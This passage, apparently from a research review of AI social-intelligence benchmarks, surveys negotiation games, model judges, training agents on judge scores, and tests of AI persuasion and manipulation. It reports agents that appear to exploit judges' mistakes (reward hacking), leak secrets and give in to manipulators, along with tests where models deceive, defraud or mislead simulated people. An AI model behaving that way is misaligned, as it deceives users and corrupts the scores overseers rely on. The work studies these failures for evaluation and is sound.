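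An agent is "robust" if it scores above 0.5 on both outcome and carefulness of process, and "negligent" if it scores below 0.5 on both. It is "lucky" if only its outcome score is above 0.5, and "ineffective" if only its process score is.

The study tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each against Gemini 3 Flash. They almost always booked the meeting or closed the deal. But in purchases the average outcome was close to zero, meaning the buyer's agent paid nearly the highest price its user would accept. GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of purchases, and the other three were ineffective in about 90%.

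It's odd that the agents negotiated so carefully and still got bad prices. They may have bargained badly in ways that the reasonable-agent program doesn't detect, or the seller may have refused to lower the price. A human score against the same seller would help distinguish these explanations, but the study doesn't include one. Telling the agents to get the best possible result raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.12.

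The models did better at scheduling. Every model was robust in more than half of the tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash was robust in 90%. However, the reported average scheduling outcome is below the midpoint, which is hard to reconcile with these figures unless the two results come from different prompts.

In scheduling tasks where the other party tried to manipulate them, all the models except Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely refused to deal with that party. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash got substantially worse meeting times in these cases.

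### Which skills go with winning

If outcomes measure social intelligence, they should also help identify the skills behind it. *Communicate-Predict-Act* (Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein, 2026) ran 928 matches with eight models across five games that mix cooperation and competition. In each round, the players talk in pairs, privately predict what the others will do and then act. GPT-5 came first. As in SocialGym, the differences between models shrank when players couldn't communicate.

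Players who influenced others and whose own actions were easy to predict tended to win. Predicting other players accurately and planning far ahead mattered least. Using all seven measures of a player's behavior to predict which of two players would score higher gave an accuracy of 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using the models' overall ratings gave 0.67.

This seems to conflict with SocialGym, where models with better theory of mind won more often, but the two studies measured theory of mind differently. SocialGym used models' scores on written tests, and stronger models tend to do well on both the tests and the games. Shoresh and colleagues measured how well a player predicted its opponents in a given match. A model could need some theory of mind to compete at all without gaining much from slightly better predictions.

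The finding about influence is less certain than the game results. GPT-5 mini scored influence, planning and learning from the conversations and the players' private reasoning, and a second judge's scores matched exactly only 54% of the time. Influence may also result partly from winning, since other players have good reason to listen to a player who is ahead.

### What counts as winning

In SocialGym's version of Bargaining, two players divide ten tokens in each round, and both get nothing if they can't agree. The player with more tokens wins, so a player does better to turn down four tokens than to let the other player get six. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half and won 56% of its games, while GPT-4o accepted 22% and won 76%. If only a player's own tokens counted, accepting such offers would often be sensible.

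This matters even more in cooperative games. SocialGym leaves four of these games out of its Elo ratings and instead reports how often each model outscored the others, not counting ties as wins. In Stag Hunt, players do best if they all hunt the stag together. If all four players do so every time, they tie, so a model could score 0% by cooperating perfectly.

Shoresh and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also comparing models across parallel matches, in which each model plays the same game against the same opponents. A model that lowers every player's score does badly in that comparison, even if it outscores the others in its own match.

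Scoring meetings involves a similar choice. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), which trains small models on scheduling and purchasing, gives 0 both for a meeting at the user's least favorite available time and for no meeting at all. Scoring a deal the same as no deal makes sense for a purchase at the buyer's limit, but most people would rather hold an important meeting at a bad time than not hold it. *CalBench* (2026) treats scheduling as cooperation instead. Its agents try to agree on times while disrupting existing plans as little as possible, and the benchmark compares their result with the best solution a planner with all the information could find.

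Games also suspend many ordinary norms. The judge in SocialGym gave almost every player a perfect score for social rules, because lying is part of the game. A werewolf who deceives the village is playing well, but deceiving a colleague would be a serious fault. STSS does not measure feelings, so a party scores the same whether its five guests are happy or resentful.

The largest omission is the effect on relationships. Microsoft Research acknowledges that pushing a senior executive too hard over a meeting time can damage a relationship worth more than the time slot, and that compromise is sometimes the right result, but its tasks are all one-time encounters. If Theo's agent negotiated Mara down to 151 euros, it would score 0.95, even if she then refused to lend him a pump.

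## How far model judges can be trusted, and what training on their scores does

No game rule or agreed price can settle whether a remark was tactful, so most tests of everyday conversation still need a judge. Human judges are expensive. For *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) spent $132,400 on recruiting and training people to compare models' replies, and they also tested how well model judges do the same job. The accuracy of model judges affects more than rankings, because researchers now train agents on judges' scores, and those agents can learn the judges' mistakes.

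### What people voted on

The SocialArena benchmark has 5,702 scenarios and 17,676 human votes. It covers role-playing, mental state reasoning (inferring what the characters think and feel) and behavioral reasoning (choosing what to say or do). Qwen3-235B wrote the scenarios from templates that combine features such as the number of characters, their relationship, whether their interests conflict and how formal the setting is. Each prompt also included ten keywords from a chapter of a random book, because the model otherwise kept writing the same few scenes.

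In one scenario, two former colleagues, Alex and Jamie, meet in a café. Alex's company has just raised money, while Jamie has worked three weekends in a row and recently answered emails at 2 a.m. The model has to set out Alex's thoughts under headings such as emotions, beliefs and intentions, then write Alex's next turn in one to three sentences. The test ends before Jamie reacts, so it is much shorter than SOTOPIA or AgentSense.

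Annotators compare replies from two unnamed models and decide whether A is better, B is better, both are good or both are poor. They must give reasons. At least three people vote on each pair and the majority decides. The votes produce Elo ratings, as in SocialGym. GPT-5.1 came first of 15 models, narrowly ahead of Qwen3-Max and Doubao Seed 1.8.

Six of the ten most common themes in the annotators' comments concerned behavior, and most of those comments were negative. Wang and colleagues conclude that models understand social situations better than they act in them. The guidelines may have contributed to this result, because they allowed credit for a correct analysis only if it led to better behavior.

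### The judge test

Three experts labeled a random sample of cases for the judge test and checked each other's work, which left 152 cases. Four models and a group of human annotators then labeled the same cases and explained their choices.

| Judge | Correct label, % | Matching reason, % |
|---|---|---|
| People | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.7 | 15.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44.7 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1 | 20.4 |
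| Qwen3-Max | 42.8 | 25.0 |

The four models scored above the 25% expected from random guessing among four labels. But 43.6% of the votes in the main study favored reply B, so if the 152 cases are similar, a judge that always answered "B" would do about as well. The models' reasons were worse than their labels. GPT-5.4 chose the right label in 67 cases and gave a matching reason in only 31.

The human score probably overstates human accuracy a little. In the main study, all three annotators agreed on 39% of cases, two agreed on 53%, and all three differed on 8%. Two annotators picked at random would therefore agree about 57% of the time (0.39 + 0.53/3). If each matched the correct label 84% of the time and their errors were independent, they would agree about 72% of the time. Actual agreement was lower, so the 152 cases were probably clearer than most, which makes the models' performance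 on them look worse.

In SocialGym, a model judge gave the more successful player the higher score 92.5% of the time, which seems to contradict these results, but that judge had a transcript showing who had won. In the café, the judge has to predict the effect of a line that nobody has answered yet. Alex might offer Jamie a job or ask how he is coping, and either reply could be kind or clumsy depending on how proud Jamie is.

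The two tests also score judges differently. SocialGym's test left out ties, while SocialArena's includes cases where both replies are good or both are poor, and counts a judge as wrong if it picks a winner in them.

A judge that is unreliable on single replies can still rank models well. If it prefers the better model's reply only 55% of the time and its errors are random, the better model still has about a 98% chance of coming out ahead over 400 comparisons. But if the judge has a consistent bias, such as favoring flattery, more comparisons only make a wrong ranking look more certain. Training on the judge's scores is riskier still, because an agent that flatters more will get higher scores.

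### Imitation and self-play with GPT-4 as judge

*SOTOPIA-π* (2024) describes an early attempt to train a social agent on a judge's ratings. The researchers started with Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, and used GPT-4 as both teacher and judge. The training had three steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 100 new social tasks per round, and ten pairs of characters play each one.
2. GPT-4 plays both characters, which provides conversations to imitate. In a later round, the small model plays both characters itself.
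3. GPT-4 rates how far each character achieved its goal. The researchers keep the best conversations, such as the top 20% of the self-played ones for each task, and train the small model to reproduce them.

They tested the agents on SOTOPIA's hard scenes with GPT-3.5 as the partner. GPT-4 and human raters both scored 28 conversations per agent.

| Agent | Goal score from GPT-4 | Goal score from people | Gap | Correlation between the two |
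|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Self-play only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Imitation only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Imitation, then self-play | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

GPT-4 rated the fully trained agent almost as highly as itself, but human raters still put the agent about a point behind. The gap between GPT-4's scores and the human scores had grown to four times its original size, and GPT-4 and the human raters agreed less about which conversations had gone well.

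GPT-4 probably doesn't overrate the improvement from training just because it spreads its scores over a wider range than people do. It scored itself 2.64 points above untrained Mistral, and people put that difference at 2.36 points, or 89% as much. GPT-4 put the improvement from training at 2.46 points, but people put it at 1.40, only 57% as much. A preference for its own style doesn't explain this either, since GPT-4 overrated its own conversations by less than half as much as the trained agent's.

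The training did improve the agent. Its believability score from human raters rose from 5.25 to 7.30, a statistically significant gain. The increase in its goal score from human raters just missed significance (p = 0.059), which isn't surprising with 28 conversations.

The trained agent may also have become too accommodating. Human raters gave GPT-3.5 a goal score of 2.98 with untrained Mistral as its partner, 3.64 with GPT-4, and 5.55 with the fully trained agent. SOTOPIA-π interprets this as a sign that more conversations ended in agreements that suited both sides. But GPT-3.5 did better than the trained agent in those conversations, which would also happen if the agent gave in easily.

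### Credit for single lines

A score for a whole conversation doesn't tell an agent which of its lines helped. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, therefore gave every line a score of its own. Once a conversation is over, GPT-4o reads all of it and rates how much each line contributed. The line's reward is

r = G × A,

where G is the goal score for the conversation and A is the line's contribution, from 0 to 1. Suppose Theo buys the bicycle and gets a goal score of 9. Asking Mara why she is selling might have a contribution of 0.8 and earn 7.2, while a remark about the weather with a contribution of 0.1 earns 0.9. In a failed negotiation with a goal score of 2, the same question would earn 1.6.

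Yu and colleagues calculated similar rewards for relationships and knowledge, put all three on a common scale and averaged them. They then trained a separate reward model to predict a line's reward from the conversation up to that point. They trained the agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, first to imitate GPT-4o's conversations and then to write lines that the reward model scored highly.

Training worked much better when GPT-4o saw how a conversation ended before assigning credit. The resulting agent scored 7.81 for goals on the hard set. An agent trained without this information scored only 6.69, slightly below the 6.76 from imitation alone.

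Yu and colleagues also checked for reward hacking, where a system raises its score without getting better at the task. They had five models judge the agent, and all five scored it higher than the imitation-only version, by 0.9 to 1.5 points. The gain depended more on the agent's conversation partner than on the judge. It was about 1.5 points with GPT-4o, 0.4 with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

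They conclude that there was no reward hacking, but their human ratings are less reassuring:

| Agent | Goal score from GPT-4o | Goal score from people | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with SOTOPIA-π's method | 6.84 | 5.41 | 0.67 |
| Line-by-line rewards, goals only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 0.75 |
| Line-by-line rewards, all three | 7.81 | 5.89 | 0.87 |

Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards raised the scores GPT-4o gave by 0.60, but raised those people gave by only 0.09. The other four judges may have missed this gap because they make the same mistakes as GPT-4o.

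The correlation went up even though GPT-4o's overrating grew from 1.4 to 1.9 points. Correlation measures whether the judge and people agree on which conversations went better. A judge that added two points to every human score would have a correlation of 1, so a high correlation doesn't rule out inflated scores.

The agent also became worse at keeping secrets, which none of its three rewards covered. On the full benchmark, its secrets score fell from −0.09 after imitation training to −0.61. With other weightings of the same rewards, it fell to between −0.74 and −1.31. The average of all seven SOTOPIA scores still rose, from 3.55 to 3.94, so the leaks can't be seen from the average alone.

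Another method from 2025, adaptive mode policy optimization (AMPO), trains an agent to choose how much to reason before each line. The agent can answer at once or first work through how the other side might respond.

Yu and colleagues cite a score of 7.50 for AMPO on the hard set, compared with 7.17 for their own agent with GPT-4o as the partner. They consider the comparison unfair because AMPO uses more than 640 tokens (words or parts of words) per line on average, including its reasoning, while their agent writes its reply directly.

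### SocialRL: a reward at every turn

Yu and colleagues' method trains the agent on each line separately, so the agent never practices a plan that takes several turns to work. SocialRL, from a different group than SocialArena, trains on complete conversations and combines a reward for each turn with a reward for the final result.

For the turn-by-turn part, Wang and colleagues use Qwen3.5-35B as the reward model and score each line on six dimensions:

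- goal advancement: whether the line moves the agent toward its own goal
- strategic positioning: whether the tactic suits the situation
- relational attunement: whether the line handles the other person's feelings and dignity well
- persona consistency: whether it fits the profile
- contextual coherence: whether it follows from the conversation
- turn quality: whether it is concise and natural

The reward model writes two to four yes-or-no criteria for each dimension, tailored to that moment in the conversation. If Mara is about to name a price, one criterion might be whether she stays above 150 euros. The score r for a dimension is the share of its criteria that the line meets, and the turn's reward is a weighted average:

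R(turn) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆,

where the weights w add up to 1. The reward model also sets the weights. It favors rapport and coherence early on, goals in the middle, and a balance of goals and relationship at the end.

The agent receives 0.3 × R(turn) for each line, plus the outcome score after the last one. If a typical line has an R(turn) of 0.8, eight lines earn a total of 1.92. If success at the end is worth 1 point, the agent would get more from the reward model's scores for its lines than from reaching its goal.

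To assign credit over many turns, SocialRL trains a second network to predict how well a conversation will go from its current state. The agent learns from the difference between this prediction and what happens. With GPT-5.5 as the partner, goal achievement was 63.3% for the full method and 53.4% when Wang and colleagues compared the rewards with a group average instead.

They also removed parts of the reward to see what effect each had. These results are for Qwen2.5-7B on the SOTOPIA-π scenes, again with GPT-5.5 as the partner. The relationship score, from −1 to 1, is the judge's estimate of how much the partner's opinion of the agent changed.

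| Version | Goals achieved, % | Relationship change |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.5 | 0.458 |
| Outcome reward only | 53.2 | 0.460 |
| Without goal advancement | 55.3 | 0.486 |
| Without relational attunement | 61.8 | 0.401 |
| Best-scoring fixed weights for goals | 60.9 | 0.468 |
| Full SocialRL | 63.3 | 0.516 |

Training on the outcome reward alone produced almost no improvement. Without the relational attunement term, the agent still reached its goals nearly as often, but its relationship score fell below that of the untrained model. Training can therefore make an agent better at reaching its goals while lowering its relationship score, and a benchmark that reported only goals would have shown a clear improvement.

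One pair of transcripts shows how much a score can depend on the judge's rules. The agent plays Ethan, who has to get his friend Benjamin to play a board game faster without offending him. The untrained agent said "Sure, take your time", and Benjamin then set himself a one-minute limit. The judge scored the agent 0 on the goal because Ethan hadn't proposed anything. The trained agent suggested a timer and scored 1, but Benjamin had already invited Ethan to "call a timer" in his opening line. In both conversations, Benjamin agreed to play faster and the relationship score was +0.6. The trained agent took more initiative, but the jump from 0 to 1 makes the difference look larger than it was.

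### New scenes, but not new partners

SocialRL's gains carried over to AgentSense, whose film and television scenes weren't part of the training. The table gives goal scores before and after training, averaged over four partners:

| Model | SOTOPIA-π, % | AgentSense, % | SOTOPIA hard set (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3 → 52.3 | 58.4 → 66.7 | 4.55 → 5.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.8 → 54.7 | 73.3 → 80.5 | 6.68 → 7.07 |
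| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4 → 59.6 | 86.0 → 87.2 | 6.72 → 6.89 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.5 → 52.3 | 46.3 → 68.1 | 5.82 → 6.67 |

The weakest model, Gemma, gained 21.8 points on AgentSense, while Llama gained only 1.2, partly because it was already at 86%. Relationship scores on AgentSense also rose for all four models. For Qwen3-8B, the paper's text reports a gain of 0.293, but the averages in its results table differ by only 0.052. The study didn't report AgentSense's scores for private facts, so it's unclear whether the agents also got better at working out what others were hiding.

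It is still unknown whether the gains carry over to new partners, because the tests used the same four partners as training. The gains also varied among these four. On the hard set, the average gain was 0.8 points with Qwen2.5-7B as the partner, 1.1 with Qwen3-8B, 0.9 with Qwen3.5-35B and zero with GPT-5.5. Two of the trained models scored lower with GPT-5.5 than before training, with Qwen3-8B falling from 6.58 to 5.94 and Gemma from 7.05 to 6.22. On the SOTOPIA-π scenes, all four models improved with GPT-5.5, so the problem seems specific to a strong partner in scenes with a lot of conflict. The agents may have learned to win over partners that give in easily.

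The same judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, appears to have scored all of these benchmarks. Three annotators checked its scores on 100 conversations, and their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.93 for goals and 0.95 for relationships. These correlations are much higher than GPT-4's in SOTOPIA, perhaps because the judge had to find a clear "yes" or a firm commitment before it counted a goal as achieved. But Wang and colleagues don't report the annotators' average scores before and after training, so the check can't show whether the judge overrates trained agents.

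### A better agent, or one fitted to the judge

The two studies with human averages suggest that a higher score from a model judge usually reflects some real improvement and some overrating by the judge. The gain from SOTOPIA-π's training was 57% as large in human ratings as in GPT-4's. Yu and colleagues' agent scored 0.97 points higher than the agent trained with SOTOPIA-π's method when GPT-4o rated them, but only 0.48 points higher when people did.

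The later part of a gain may be the least reliable. When Yu and colleagues moved from SOTOPIA-π's method to line-by-line goal rewards, people's score rose slightly more than the judge's (0.39 compared with 0.37). When they added two more rewards, the judge's score rose by 0.60 but people's score barely changed. This is only one series of three agents, but it matches the usual pattern of over-fitting. At first, most of what raises the judge's score is also good social behavior. Once the agent has learned that behavior, the easiest way to gain more points is to exploit the judge's mistakes.

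Agents trained on a judge's scores therefore need a stricter test than other agents. People should score conversations from before and after training, without knowing which is which, and the partners should include models the agent has not interacted with before. Changing the judge helps less, since in Yu and colleagues' study five judges missed what human raters found. SocialRL's overall gain across its four benchmarks is 9.2 percentage points. If people confirmed about half of that, as they did for the two earlier methods, the real improvement would be about five points.

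## How persuasion is measured and why the measures disagree

Researchers count several different things as successful persuasion, including a stated belief, a donation and a judge's opinion of an argument. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published methods on the same fifteen models, and seven different models came first under at least one method.

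### Persuasion and manipulation

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define the main terms from the most general to the most specific:

- Influence is any change that one party brings about in another's beliefs or behavior.
- Persuasion is influence that works through the other party's own thinking, so that they could in principle resist it. Coercion doesn't qualify.
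- Rational persuasion is open persuasion by reasons and evidence.
- Manipulation is covert persuasion that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions.
- Deception is manipulation that creates false beliefs.

In the bicycle sale, Mara persuades Theo rationally if she shows him the receipt for new brakes. She deceives him if she invents a rival buyer who is coming at six. It is harder to classify the case where she mentions the brakes but not the worn chain. Jones and Bergen give selective use of facts as an example where there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation.

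*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) also distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. The attempt to manipulate is itself a process harm, because it tries to get around a person's judgment. Outcome harm follows only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. An evaluation can therefore count attempts or successes, and a model that makes many attempts may have few successes.

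### What counts as success

The most direct measure is to ask the persuadee for its opinion before and after. Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, do this with two models in conversation. In the version that Dementaviciute and colleagues used, the persuadee rates its support for a claim from 1 to 5, and the score is the change divided by the largest change possible in that direction. For an increase, that is

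score = (after − before) / (5 − before).

A persuader scores 2/3, or 0.67, for moving a persuadee from 2 to 4, but gets the full score, 1/1, for the smaller shift from 4 to 5. Dividing by the largest possible shift prevents a persuader from losing points because the persuadee already mostly agreed, but it also gives a lot of weight to the last step.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) start from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which a sender chooses what information to reveal to a receiver who updates their beliefs rationally. They measure how much the sender gains from that update. In their tests, the sender's payoff rises as the receiver moves toward the sender's claim, so in practice this is another measure of stated opinion.

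When the people being persuaded are human, researchers also need a control group, since people's answers can drift for other reasons. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate policies from 0 to 100, and compared those who had talked with a persuader with those who had chatted about something non-political. AI persuaders moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had prepared for hours and could earn bonuses. The result also depends on when researchers ask. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

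Persuasion can also be measured by whether people act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models talk to people in the UK about real petitions, then gave those people the chance to sign with their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most weren't the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies.

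Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but among the worst for getting signatures. One explanation Hackenburg and colleagues offer is that opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Information can persuade people who don't yet support a cause, but supporters only need prompting to sign.

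These correlations come from few data points, and the eight strategies all raised signing by similar amounts (16 to 24 points), so a moderate relationship could have been missed. Large differences can also appear on both measures. In the comparison with human experts, AI changed opinions more than professional canvassers did and raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3% of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6% for the canvassers.

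Other evaluations rate how persuasive a text is without trying to persuade anyone. A judge may choose the more persuasive of two arguments, or a model may rewrite someone's text and be scored on how much more persuasive the new version is. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but they measure how persuasive a text seems, which depends on the standard used to judge it. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), for instance, models ranked highest in human ratings of political debates but did much worse on logic.

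### Nine methods on the same models

A 2026 review, *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, counted 30 fully automated methods in 27 papers. Dementaviciute and colleagues chose nine with public code that they could run and adapt. They left out tournaments because a model's result depends on which other models take part. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between each method's ranking and a general capability score, which combines a knowledge and reasoning test with an instruction-following test.

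| Method | What the model must do | What the score records | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rational persuasion** | | | |
| Subjective Opinion | argue for a claim on a social or political issue | change in stated support | 0.90 |
| Rationale | justify choosing one argument over another | how often a judge prefers it to GPT-4's version | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | talk a simulated person into eating less meat | change in stated intention | 0.63 |
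| Rewrite Text | make a human-written text more persuasive | rating by a model trained on human judgments | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | talk a reluctant persuadee into a harmless request | judge's rating of effectiveness | 0.50 |
| **Manipulation** | | | |
| MakeMeSay | get the persuadee to say a secret word without noticing | share of games won | 0.58 |
| MakeMePay | obtain a donation by fraud | average amount given | −0.04 |
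| False Claim | convince the persuadee of something untrue | share of answers that repeat it | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | defend a wrong answer in a group of three | shift in the other two agents' answers | left out as unreliable |

GPT-4.1-mini played the persuadee in all seven methods that needed one, and GPT-4o was the judge in the three that needed a judge. Neither was among the fifteen models tested. In three of the original studies, each model also played the persuadee in its own test, so a model that was hard to convince would have looked like a poor persuader. Using the same persuadee for every model removes this problem, which also affected SOTOPIA when models played against themselves.

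The mean rank correlation between the eight reliable methods of measuring persuasion was 0.25, and the best-matched pair reached 0.73. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two methods and last on another. The mean is uncertain because there were only fifteen models, but even the top of its interval (0.00 to 0.50) is below 0.7, a common standard for two tests of the same ability.

Most of the agreement between methods came from the weaker models. The mean correlation was 0.35 among the ten models the researchers ran locally and 0.00 among the five they accessed through an API, which included the strongest models. Most methods ranked the smallest models near the bottom but disagreed about the rest. Five models are too few for a precise figure, but safety rules mostly concern these more capable models, and the methods did not rank them consistently.

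Random noise can't explain much of this. The researchers split each method's items in half many times and checked whether both halves scored the models alike. For eight methods this reliability was between 0.82 and 0.99. The correlation that two methods would show without noise is estimated as

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability A × reliability B).

If two methods correlate at 0.25 and have reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.98, the correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.25 / 0.90, or 0.28. Across the eight methods, the correction raised the mean correlation only from 0.25 to 0.29. The researchers left Mislead Debate out of the later analysis because its reliability was 0.74, which probably resulted from their cap on the length of its messages.

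The choice of judge and persuadee affected the rankings less than the method did. Changing the judge left the rankings almost the same for Rationale and MakeMeSay (correlations of 0.97 or higher) and fairly similar for Benign Request (0.73). Changing the persuadee gave correlations of 0.77 and 0.83 on the two methods where the researchers tried it. But changing the persuadee's personality had a larger effect. In Reduce Meat, the rankings for an easily persuaded character and a stubborn one had a correlation of −0.30, so models that did better with one tended to do worse with the other.

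### Unable or unwilling

Part of the disagreement comes from refusals. Of the seven academic studies behind these methods, five don't report how they handled refusals. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero, the same as an attempt that persuades nobody. When they excluded refusals and empty replies, the mean correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34.

Almost all of that increase came from two tasks and two models. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, which accounts for 60% of the increase. Most of the rest came from MakeMePay, where Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every time. One model's refusals on one task can noticeably change how well two evaluations seem to agree.

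These figures count only open refusals. In False Claim, models also declined by writing something else, usually a correction of the claim they were asked to defend. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever refused openly but corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. If both open refusals and these substitutions are counted, models declined to write between 12% (EXAONE 4.0.1) and 84% (Claude Fable 5.1) of the paragraphs as asked.

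Models that declined more often to support the false claim scored lower, with a rank correlation of −0.81. But when the researchers counted only the paragraphs that did support the claim, the models that declined most were the most persuasive. GPT-5.6 Sol convinced the persuadee 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63%.

The score on such a task is roughly

score = share of attempts made × success rate when attempting.

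GPT-5.6 Sol tried to persuade about 36% of the time and succeeded in 91% of those attempts, so its overall score should be near 0.36 × 0.91, or 33%. A model that tried 88% of the time and had the median success rate of 63% would score 0.88 × 0.63, or 55%. The second model would look much more persuasive overall, even though it succeeds less often when it tries.

Counting only real attempts also raised False Claim's mean correlation with the other methods from −0.26 to 0.38. However, the models may have complied on different questions. If a model argues only for false claims that sound plausible, its success rate will be higher than that of a model that argues for all of them. A fairer comparison would use only the claims that every model agreed to defend.

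A low score on a manipulative task can therefore mean that a model can't manipulate or that it won't. The two cases need different responses because new instructions or further training might remove a model's reluctance without changing its ability. Developers can distinguish them by testing a model before its final safety training. OpenAI, which created MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, runs both tests before and after that training. Outside researchers usually have only the released model, so Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals, including indirect ones, separately from success.

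### Honest argument and manipulation

Agreement between methods also depends on the kind of task. Results from the five rational persuasion methods correlate moderately with one another (mean 0.56). Results from the three reliable manipulative methods are almost uncorrelated, both with one another (0.03) and with the rational ones (0.06). Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five rational methods and in the bottom two on all three manipulative ones.

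In this comparison, agreement between methods seems to depend less on what they count as success than on whether the model has to argue honestly or deceive someone. Methods that score the same thing, whether belief, behavior or the quality of an argument, had a mean correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.30 for methods that score different things. The difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the methods disagree mainly because some measure beliefs and others measure actions.

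The rational methods may agree partly because capable models do well on all of them. Subjective Opinion correlates more strongly with general capability (0.90) than with any other persuasion method. SocialGym's ratings had a similar problem, since they agreed almost as well with tests of general knowledge as with tests of theory of mind.

A partial correlation estimates how well two methods, A and B, would still agree without the influence of capability, C:

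r(AB without C) = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²)).

Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat have a correlation of 0.56 with each other, and of 0.90 and 0.63 with capability. Controlling for capability removes their correlation, because the numerator of the partial correlation is 0.56 − 0.90 × 0.63, or about zero. False Claim and Reduce Meat have a correlation of −0.11, but controlling for capability raises it to 0.39. False Claim's correlation with capability is −0.57, so the numerator is −0.11 + 0.57 × 0.63, or 0.25. These two methods looked unrelated because capable models do well on Reduce Meat and decline False Claim.

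Controlling for capability lowers the mean correlation between the eight methods from 0.25 to 0.15. It also shrinks the gap in correlation between pairs of methods that share a task type and pairs that don't, from 0.40 to 0.13. Excluding refusals, without controlling for capability, shrinks this gap to 0.16. Little of the gap may therefore remain once both capability and willingness are taken into account.

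The split between rational and manipulative methods is also tentative. Dementaviciute and colleagues tried eighteen ways of grouping the methods, and the best of eighteen can look good by chance. When they corrected for that, the p-value for this grouping rose from 0.036 to 0.39, and no other grouping was significant either. With only eight methods, the test had little chance of detecting a difference. Eight methods can be divided into groups of five and three in 56 ways, so even the most extreme division would have a p-value of 0.018 before correction.

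Classifying Benign Request as rational is also debatable. The reason for doing so is that its goal is harmless, but its prompt lists fifteen manipulative strategies the persuader can use. The results apply to the nine methods as adapted, not necessarily to the originals. A persuadee as weak as GPT-4.1-mini may also hide differences between strong persuaders.

### How often models manipulate

The nine methods all tell the model to persuade and score how well it does. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) instead scores whether the model tries. It gave models 600 topics, from harmless facts to clearly harmful ideas, and had another model judge whether each message was an attempt to persuade. Many models attempted persuasion on harmful topics where they would refuse a direct request for help. But the prompt told them to persuade, so the test shows whether a model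 follows such an instruction, not whether it would try to persuade people unprompted.

Using manipulative techniques more often doesn't reliably make a model more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro talk with people about public policy, finance and health in studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. In one condition, they instructed the model to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive. On public policy, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative technique in the first condition and 8.8% in the second. Both versions changed beliefs more than a set of information cards did, but their effects did not differ significantly from each other.

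The results for finance and health were less uniform. On some measures of belief, the version told to manipulate had a larger effect, but the researchers counted manipulative techniques only in the policy conversations. They also found more manipulation when a model played the participant than when a real person did. Tests with simulated participants may therefore overstate how often a model manipulates people.

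Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested whether a model that manipulates a lot in one situation also does so in others. They ran six models through six environments, with 13,590 scenarios in total. They varied the instructions (from forbidding manipulation to permitting it), the incentives, and the difficulty of succeeding honestly.

| Environment | What the score records | What affected it most |
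|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | overstating by more than 10% what the goods are worth to the agent | penalty for lying |
| Village | tokens the agent keeps instead of sharing | instructions |
| Debate | success in moving a jury toward a false claim | the jury's initial opinion |
| Sales | misleading or false answers to a buyer | quality of the product |
| Committee | bias toward a favored candidate in a private rating | quality of the candidates |
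| Inbox | burying messages on a particular topic | instructions |

The mean rank correlation between pairs of the first five environments was 0.055, and four of the ten correlations were negative. The model that manipulated most in Debate manipulated least in Sales. Zaman and colleagues conclude that models have no stable tendency to manipulate.

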